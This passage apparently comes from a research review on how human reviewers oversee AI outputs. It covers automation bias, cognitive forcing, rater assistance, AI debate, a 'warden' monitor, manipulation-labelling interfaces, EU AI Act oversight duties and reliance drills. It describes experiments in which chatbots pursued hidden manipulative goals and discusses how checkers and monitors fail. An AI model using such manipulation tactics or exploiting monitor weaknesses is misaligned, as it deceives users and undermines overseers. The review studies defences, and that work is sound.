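The adjusted difference in reasoning scores is plausibly between 8.3 and 19.7 points. These averages understate the effect of a single planted error, because half of the second group's cases had no planted errors. If physicians in that group did as well on those cases as the other group, they made the correct first-choice diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors, compared with 90.5 per cent when the advice was sound.

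The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead people after 20 hours of training. But because every participant had taken the course, it doesn't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30, in which case the course would have prevented more than half of the loss.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. They argue that the goal should be calibrated trust, which matches how often a source is right. A physician who reads an error in a respected textbook may also make the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. To show that people were misled because the advice came from a machine, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to another group and attribute it to a colleague or a book.

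The 29-point gap on the three altered cases also reflects both the harm done by bad advice and the benefit of good advice, because one group received harmful advice and the other received helpful advice. If physicians without any advice would have diagnosed 75 per cent of these cases correctly, good advice would account for about 16 points of the gap and bad advice for about 13. The trial had no group without advice, so the true split is unknown.

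The result is still a concern despite this objection, because calibrated trust requires a physician to notice when a recommendation does not fit the case, and these physicians often failed to.

Long experience partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

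The first ten suggestions in that experiment were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Reviewers who practice on a system that happens to be right may therefore learn to stop checking it. Including known errors in the practice gives them a reason to keep checking.

### Closer to a direct test

The medical trials do not compare trained with untrained reviewers, which would be the direct test. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested how access to a language model affected 60 physicians, all of them trained. A later trial of a nudge also used only trained physicians. In a 2026 pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, second-year medical students heard a lecture on the limits of AI before they diagnosed cases with a chatbot.

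*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised trial that gave people an inoculation lesson about AI as a source of information. The lesson made them trust AI less in general, but AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before. The participants were not professional reviewers.

Orchinik and Rand found the reverse. Their warning about political persuasion reduced the chatbot's influence but barely changed general trust in AI. The difference may lie in the task. Somebody who knows that a chatbot is arguing for one side can discount its whole case, but knowing that a chatbot sometimes gets facts wrong still leaves them to find out which of its statements are false.

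Noticing a problem may not be enough either. The same source summarises a study in which 77 people used a chatbot that inserted plausible false statements into its answers. People who relied on it too much often skipped reading the task properly and copied whole paragraphs. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it anyway. A course would need to teach what to do when in doubt, as well as how to recognise errors.

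More specific lessons cover where a particular model tends to fail. Researchers look for types of question that the model often gets wrong and describe these types to users. For example, a model might make 10 errors in 100 answers, with 4 of them among the 10 answers that involve dates. A reviewer who knew this could find up to 40 per cent of the errors by checking a tenth of the answers. If a model's errors were spread thinly over dozens of types of question, reviewers would have too many patterns to remember.

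A 2023 attempt to teach users about a language model's errors did not make them more accurate when they worked with the model. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why and concludes that the approach could still work. One possible reason is the way researchers measured success. A user who learns that a model is unreliable on dates may rightly ignore its answer, but she will still get the question wrong if she does not know the date herself. Her score then stays the same even though she judges the model better. That improvement would be useful to a reviewer whose job is to flag doubtful answers for an expert, but it may not last, because a new version of the model can fail on different questions.

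Koyuturk and colleagues compared two lessons on writing prompts, one general and one about sycophancy, without an untrained control group. Before and after the lesson, their 60 participants ranked items by usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The AI gave better advice after the lessons because people asked for it more effectively, and practice at the task could have contributed to that improvement. The result does not show that people became better at judging the advice.

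None of these trials randomly assigned working reviewers to take a course or not and then tested them on AI outputs. Cost may be one reason. A trial modelled on the one in Pakistan would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each given either sound or flawed advice. If scores varied as much as they did there, the trial would need about 240 physicians for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a course that halved the 14-point loss. A cheaper design would give every physician the same mixture of right and wrong advice, so that only the course differed, and would use many more than six cases. It would also show whether the trained physicians had become better at telling good advice from bad or had merely stopped following the AI's advice.

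## Experiments that give reviewers aids instead of lessons

An employer can change what a reviewer sees, when she sees it, or who else checks the output, instead of training her. These aids leave the decision to her, unlike a filter that blocks outputs automatically. In experiments, many such aids helped, but some caused new mistakes because people trusted the aid when it was wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

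Designers have often tried to prevent over-reliance (accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong) by having the AI explain itself, hoping that people would read the explanation and notice bad reasons. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely make this effort and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. The researchers therefore tested "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and enforced pauses before a diagnosis.

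The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each one, had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestions, or had to click a button to see them.

These three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestions immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so reviewers may well switch such a step off if they can. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more, so they may give the least help to the reviewers who need it most. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists interfaces without friction among the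 causes of over-reliance because they give users the impression that checking is unnecessary.

Deciding first also produces an independent verdict. Suppose a reviewer is right on 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 85 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about two-thirds of the questions, and when they agree they will be right 94 per cent of the time. The employer can send the remaining third to a second reviewer. If the first reviewer instead reads the AI's answer before deciding and always adopts it, the two will agree on everything, and their agreement will be no extra evidence that the answer is right.

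### Showing evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has worked on "rater assistance", in which an AI helps people find flaws in another AI's output. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the project, Bridgers (2024) described the main difficulty, which is that an assistant can raise people's average accuracy and still make them less accurate than they would be alone whenever it is wrong. Bridgers had no results to report.

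*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users, and used trained fact-checkers' verdicts as the answer key. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

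The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent, while the majority vote's fell only to 71.3 per cent. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3 per cent, better than either achieved alone. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

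They also tested nine versions of the assistant, each on a separate group of raters. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 hard sentences with two of the versions and with no assistant. (The other figures in the bottom row imply the 45 per cent.)

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | All hard sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
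| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Only the version with search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, despite a notice that it could be misleading. A bonus that could double their pay did not solve this problem.

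At the rates in the table, raters who see the AI's verdict do better than raters who see only the evidence only if the AI is right more than 74 per cent of the time. But if it is right more than 76 per cent of the time, the AI alone does better than raters who see its verdict. The rates could be different on easier sentences, but the calculation suggests that a reviewer should rarely both see the verdict and have the final say.

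When the researchers collected more ratings with the evidence-only version and took a majority vote, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3 per cent. Some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the rise.

### Two AIs that argue

An assistant that argues for one answer can mislead people, so another option is debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps judges who already hold strong beliefs. They chose 68 judges from a pool of 650 people. Half of the judges accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They assessed specific claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

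Each judge gave an initial verdict, then followed three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then gave a final verdict. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated, while in others a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer.

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Single adviser: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
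| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, so accepting the scientific consensus did not protect them from a well-argued false claim. Sceptical judges improved with either method, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

The experiment also shows the limits of deciding first. Every judge committed to an answer before reading any arguments, but when a single adviser argued against a correct first answer, judges kept it only 49 per cent of the time.

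The comparison favours debate because the single adviser was wrong about half the time, more often than most AI systems people would choose to consult. Judges were right in 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong (calculated by combining the published figures). At those rates, judges would have done as well with an adviser that was right 70 per cent of the time as they did with debate. Debate is therefore most valuable when nobody knows how reliable the AI is.

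Debate did poorly at Google DeepMind, where raters who saw reports arguing for both verdicts scored 64.9 per cent on the hard sentences, the lowest of the ten groups. These raters had to read twice as much text as any other group and could not question the debaters. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the text. The researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. They also note that debate has mainly helped when the debaters know something the judge does not, whereas these raters could search the web themselves. Two-sided arguments also had mixed results in Recchia and colleagues' study, where they helped people on questions the model had got wrong but did not help significantly overall.

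### A second AI that warns the user

The aids described so far help people judge whether a claim is true, but others help people notice that an AI is trying to influence them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions while talking to an AI: which candidate to hire, how much access to give a coding agent, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

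Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private advice but could not block anything. The manipulative AI achieved its goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one.

The warden also raised false alarms. In the hiring task, for example, it wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. It reduced the success of honest AIs, which were trying to help people make a suitable decision, by 8.6 percentage points.

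Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative, which is probably a far larger share than at most workplaces. If a successful manipulation does as much harm as a needless rejection of honest help, and the rates of both mistakes stay the same as in the experiment, a warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If one in 100 is, a successful manipulation would have to do about 24 times as much harm as a needless rejection for the warden to do more good than harm. Manipulation may be that harmful when an agent asks for access to a company's files, but not when a chatbot suggests a better title for a report.

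The researchers also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. In one set, manipulators succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden. A warden as capable as the manipulator reduced the rate to 10.8 per cent, and one no more capable than the simulated user reduced it to 13.5 per cent. The second result is encouraging for scalable oversight because it suggests a weak model can help protect people from a stronger one, at least when the stronger one has not learned to evade it.

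### Labels on manipulative sentences

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave people more detailed information about what the AI was doing. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice, for instance about managing money, without knowing that it had a harmful aim. About half of them used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative. Tags then marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When participants clicked on a reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained the tactic and the aim it might serve.

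On a scale from 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78 per cent reduction. The flattery banners that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested had no measurable effect on influence, perhaps because they described only a general tendency. DISARM pointed to a particular sentence and a motive, so users did not have to work out whether the warning applied. But DISARM combined a warning, tags and explanations, so the experiment cannot show which of them reduced the chatbot's influence.

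The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan, which no employer could count on having. When the researchers had a language model identify tactics from the text alone, its agreement with their labels was at most 0.11, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the researchers scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. This is also a problem for training, because a course can hardly teach reviewers to name tactics reliably if people who study manipulation often disagree about them.

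Every chatbot in this experiment was manipulative, so the result does not show whether people could still accept good advice from an honest chatbot that the interface had wrongly labelled.

### When the aid makes the same mistakes

Outside an experiment, another model will usually have to produce the warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such an aid in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in using AI, assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

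The trial's comparison group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second rated the recommendation for each case with a number and a traffic light, to show them which recommendations to check most carefully. Each rating was the average of scores from three models from different families.

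Physicians who saw the two cues, a traffic light and a general accuracy figure, scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The trial tested the cues together, so it cannot show whether the general accuracy figure added anything to the traffic light.

Using three families of models makes sense because a checker is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and a reviewer working alone catches 10 of them. Her employer adds a checker that flags 70 per cent of wrong answers, or none if it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot. She rejects 90 per cent of the wrong answers it flags but, because she has come to rely on it, catches only 20 per cent of those it passes.

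| Share of the chatbot's errors that the checker also makes | Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | Wrong answers the reviewer catches (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 13.8 |
| Half | 7 | 8.9 |
| All | 0 | 4 |

If the checker shares more than about 39 per cent of the chatbot's errors, the reviewer does worse with it than without it. Shared errors are plausible because developers often train models on much of the same text. If a popular website gives the wrong dose for a drug, several models may learn it. Adding checkers does not correct such an error, just as adding raters does not correct a mistake that most of them make.

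The nudge trial cannot show how serious this problem is, because the researchers inserted the errors. Other models might share a mistake that ChatGPT made on its own, but there was no particular reason to expect them to share the inserted ones. An employer could run a more realistic test by collecting mistakes the model under review has actually made and counting how many the checker passes.

In the warden experiment with people, the warden helped even though it and the manipulator were both Gemini models. A warden can detect the one-sided arguments in a hidden sales pitch without having more information about the subject than the manipulator has. Detecting a false belief is different, because a checker that has learned the wrong dose will approve it.

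People can also make the same errors as an AI. At Google DeepMind, raters working alone were right on 71.3 per cent of the hard sentences that the AI judged correctly, but on only 61.5 per cent of those it got wrong. Combining people and AI still worked because their errors only partly overlapped.

### Do aids work better than training?

The best support for this claim comes from outside AI. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than education did. In Lain and colleagues' phishing trial, warnings on emails reduced clicks by about two-thirds, while the lesson page did not reduce them.

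Hardly any of the experiments with AI compare aids with training. All the physicians in the nudge trial had already been trained in AI, so the trial shows that an aid can add something to training. It did not test the aid on untrained physicians, who might ignore the traffic light or follow it without thinking.

The warden simulations came closer to a direct test. Instead of adding a warden, the researchers told some of the simulated users to be cautious and examine claims critically, which is roughly what a short lesson teaches. This worked nearly as well as a warden, although several warden models did better. But the simulated users were language models that had the instruction in their context throughout the conversation, whereas people forget lessons and get tired.

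The Google DeepMind experiments suggest that practice can make an aid unnecessary. In a later round, raters from the same pool working without help judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. The quotations that had helped before no longer made a significant difference, and raters shown the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now did significantly worse than those without help. An employer who tested the assistant only in the first round would have missed this change.

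Practice may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers did not assign it at random. Weaker raters may have left the pool, which would raise the average even if nobody improved. Still, the result counts against the idea that people's skill at this work is fixed and only their tools can improve.

An aid also gives the reviewer something new to judge. A physician who is shown a traffic light has to decide whether to trust the light as well as the recommendation, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could be worse than no light. A course could teach her when the light tends to be wrong. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people and AI work better together when people learn the strengths and weaknesses of each. Researchers could find out whether such a course adds anything by randomly giving reviewers the aid, the course, both or neither, and testing them on a mixture of right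 and wrong outputs, including some that the aid misjudges.

### Replacing the human judge

If the AI judges better than the person, an employer might remove the person, and for some tasks the evidence supports this. When Google DeepMind's fact-checker was very confident, it was more accurate than human raters given any form of help. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. Both experiments used questions that published sources could settle.

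Judging which research is worth doing is harder, because nobody can look up the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident.

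The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so even the best score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think that future models could match people.

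Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it. A developer might be able to correct such a specific weakness.

The human figure also depended on whether the researchers had discussed the proposals. Before discussion, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers 53 per cent of the time. After discussion, the preferences they held with strong confidence agreed with those of people from a different discussion 68 per cent of the time, so the rise does not simply reflect partners giving way to each other. Some disagreements had arisen because one person had misread a proposal, a mistake a colleague could point out without any course or software.

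But high agreement does not prove the researchers were right. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If experienced researchers share a mistaken preference, that preference becomes part of the answer key, and a model that doesn't share it will score lower.

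## Reviewers at work: what employers and laws ask, and what the record shows

Employers are not entirely free to choose between training and aids. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or help doctors read scans.

### The duty to stay aware of automation bias

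Under Article 14 of the Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two trained people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

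Training is mainly the deployer's job. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of those products, the European Commission may limit Article 14 where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

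The same regulation weakened Article 4, which covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer could apparently comply with a course that teaches its reviewers very little. The regulation's preamble attributes the change to the burden on companies, especially small ones, and does not discuss whether literacy courses improve judgement.

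### What the awareness duty rests on

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found little explanation for the duty. They believe Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, and the Act's drafting history does not explain why lawmakers chose automation bias. The European Parliament cited experiments as evidence that people trust AI too much, not that awareness solves the problem, and it also asked for training and safer design.

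*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that automation bias affects beginners, experts and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

An earlier experiment that Manzey helped run suggests a less absolute view. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of the students also experienced two faults that the aid did not detect, and were told afterwards whether they had noticed them.

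In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only heard that it could fail, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second overlooked it. The first group seems to have learned about as much from one real failure as the second had learned from the training.

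Finally, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms had learned to watch for them, but not to doubt a diagnosis. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm sounded. The later experiment counted only 23 students' results, so its percentages are imprecise. Still, the two experiments together suggest that practice with failures can work where a warning does not, but that it helps mainly with the kind of failure practiced. Even thorough checking was not always enough, since one in five of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the data that contradicted it.

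The Act's wording allows for stronger measures than awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider should not be able to comply just by printing a notice about automation bias. But the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and tiredness, while the awareness duty is addressed to providers. A provider might also respond by making its system express more doubt than it should. This would protect the provider from accusations of encouraging over-reliance, but needless rejections would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions.

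Enforcing the duty will be difficult. One bad approval rarely proves bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes and sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers a selection unfair if any group's selection rate falls below 80 per cent of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. A reviewer who approves that list has broken the provider's standard, but her employer may consider the selection fair, and a court might apply a different test.

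### How employers train and check raters

Article 14 concerns systems in use, so it doesn't cover people who rate answers to train a model, and developers largely set their own rules for these raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers differ greatly in how they choose raters, instruct them and combine their judgments, and that they often explain these choices only partly or not at all.

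OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors to help train its InstructGPT models, and that they agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 per cent of the time. People choosing at random between two options would agree half of the time.

Research teams sometimes describe their procedures more fully. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which tested how well models give feedback on fiction, raters read detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already judged. After every batch, the researchers checked how often each rater agreed with the others and how long each spent on a story. They graded the work of raters whose results were unusual by hand and had other people redo about 360 responses. In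 *RideWay* (2026), two people whose jobs include labelling data compared AI agents' work and agreed on 78 per cent of 23 pairs. With so few pairs, their long-run agreement could be from about 58 to 90 per cent.

Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for accuracy, and an employer who monitors it can end up preferring the less accurate raters. Two raters who are each right 88 per cent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, agree on about 79 per cent of two-option questions. Two raters who are fooled by the same 20 answers in 100 and judge the rest correctly are right only 80 per cent of the time, but they always agree.

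Such monitoring could make shared errors worse. If a persuasive wrong answer fools most raters, a rater who spots the error looks unusual, and an employer who removes unusual raters may remove her. Grading her work by hand, as the story researchers did, reduces this risk if the grader is not fooled too. Comparing raters' answers with an expert's is safer for the same reason, but it costs more. Employers can also improve the instructions and the pay. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a study in which clear rules and higher pay both improved the work of people who label data for AI.

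### Why reviewers miss rare errors

A quiz in which half of the answers are wrong can be a misleading guide to how a reviewer will perform at work, where perhaps one answer in 100 is wrong. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with simulated airport baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

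Signal detection theory explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose a reviewer wants as many correct verdicts as possible, and a share q of outputs is wrong. Her best bar for rejecting an output is then

c = ln[(1 − q)/q] / d′.

As errors become rarer, c rises, and the reviewer should require stronger evidence before rejecting anything. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

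| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best value of c | Wrong outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

She tells correct outputs from wrong ones equally well in every row. Catching only a tenth of rare errors is sensible if a missed error does no more harm than a needless rejection, but in most reviewing jobs a missed error does more. If it does 99 times as much harm, her best value of c at an error rate of 1 per cent is 0, the same as when half of the outputs are wrong and both mistakes do equal harm. But people seem to become less ready to flag errors when they rarely find any, even if a miss would do serious harm. They also stop searching sooner.

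Reviewers can therefore become less reliable as an AI system becomes more reliable, although the overall result may still improve. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer in the table would miss 54 of the 100 errors if the error rate were 10 per cent, and nine of the 10 errors if it were 1 per cent.

In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to get people to lower their bar for reporting a target, and most failed. A short period of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and people kept the lower bar for a while after targets became rare again. The researchers then tested 125 newly trained airport security officers in the United States. The officers found a larger share of threats when threats were frequent, and they did better on rare threats after a burst of frequent ones than before it. Everyone worked through the stages in the same order, so ordinary practice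 may explain part of the improvement.

Like course A in the earlier example, this practice makes a reviewer more suspicious without making her better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It will not help her catch a wrong answer that looks right even after close inspection.

### Planting errors in the queue

Airports can provide such practice during normal work. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether she found them. The experiments with bursts of practice only partly support this method, because they put targets in half of the images, far more often than an airport could without halting its queues.

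An employer could do the same with AI outputs. Suppose ten of every 1,000 real outputs are wrong and the employer adds 100 planted errors, so that about one output in ten is wrong. If the reviewer in the table cannot tell planted errors from real ones and adjusts fully to the higher error rate, she will catch between four and five of the ten real errors instead of one. She will also reject about 17 more good outputs and have 100 more outputs to judge. Each additional real error caught therefore comes with about five needless rejections and 28 planted cases. That could be worthwhile for drug doses but not for restaurant tips. The employer could also make errors more frequent in her queue without planting any, by having an automated check handle routine outputs and leave the doubtful ones to her.

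The International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions a similar exercise, the "reliance drill". Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) define it in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* as deliberately making an AI system's output worse to see whether people still follow its advice when they would have done better alone. They compare it to the phishing simulations that companies already run. An organisation first chooses a mistake that matters but is not too obvious, and assesses the danger. After the drill, it checks that nobody was harmed and explains the drill to the people tested. Those who fail get a warning, and those who keep failing might have to take a course.

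In an example from Hunter and colleagues, doctors use an AI system to draft emails to patients. About one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error, and the software stops the doctor from sending it. If a planted error could do serious damage before anyone stopped it, as in the command of nuclear weapons, the researchers would run drills only in a separate training environment.

At that rate, drills can measure how well a workforce catches errors, but not how well an individual does. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would meet about 12 planted errors a year, and her employer would need about 100 to estimate her detection rate to within 10 percentage points. The drills also would not make errors noticeably more common. If the AI system makes a mistake in one draft in 100, the drills would raise the number of errors per 1,000 drafts from ten to eleven. Any benefit would have to come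 from the feedback, or from knowing that a test could come at any time.

Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results. One group would answer questions alone, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. The researchers would measure correct answers as well as over-reliance, to find out whether the training had made people reject good advice.

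Training reviewers to be more critical of AI may lead them to reject good outputs. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people did a "debugging" exercise meant to help them critically assess an AI system that spotted fake reviews. The exercise did not significantly improve how they relied on the system, which was generally better at the task than they were. When it disagreed with them, they tended to trust themselves more than they should have, and their average accuracy fell. An employer whose drills count only missed errors would not see this problem, so it also has to track how often reviewers reject good outputs.

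### Errors that leave no record

Some failures of oversight are well documented. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes harm from automation bias that ranges from false legal accusations to death. Hunter and colleagues discuss the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The company's system did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and police later said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the driver had paid more attention to the road.

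Such cases prove that reviewers can fail badly, but not how often they do, because the cases came to light only when somebody was visibly hurt. When a rater prefers a subtly wrong answer about tax law, the developer records an ordinary preference and nobody investigates. Even with a complete log of verdicts, a reviewer who rejects 2 per cent of outputs may be checking a system that is right 98 per cent of the time, or the system may be wrong far more often and she may have stopped reading.

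Employers can estimate the number of missed errors by having two people review the same outputs separately. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 6 of those 12. Because the second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, they seem to find about half of all errors, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the two have found 16, so about four remain. This assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If a persuasive answer fools both of them, the estimate is too low. Planting known errors avoids that problem, but it measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that the employer thought to plant.

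Workplace records also rarely show what training achieved, because employers tend to train everyone, leaving few untrained workers for comparison. Legal requirements kept the untrained group small in Rozema and Davis's phishing trial, and Article 26 could likewise leave few untrained reviewers of high-risk systems once it applies.

An employer that cannot train everyone at once could use the staggered schedule to test the training. If it has 500 reviewers and trains 100 of them each month, it can choose the order at random and give all 500 the same mixture of planted errors and known good outputs every month. Those still waiting serve as an untrained comparison group for the first four months, and later results from the reviewers trained first will show whether any benefit lasts. Where the law does not allow untrained reviewers, the employer can still randomly assign people to a shorter or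 longer course.
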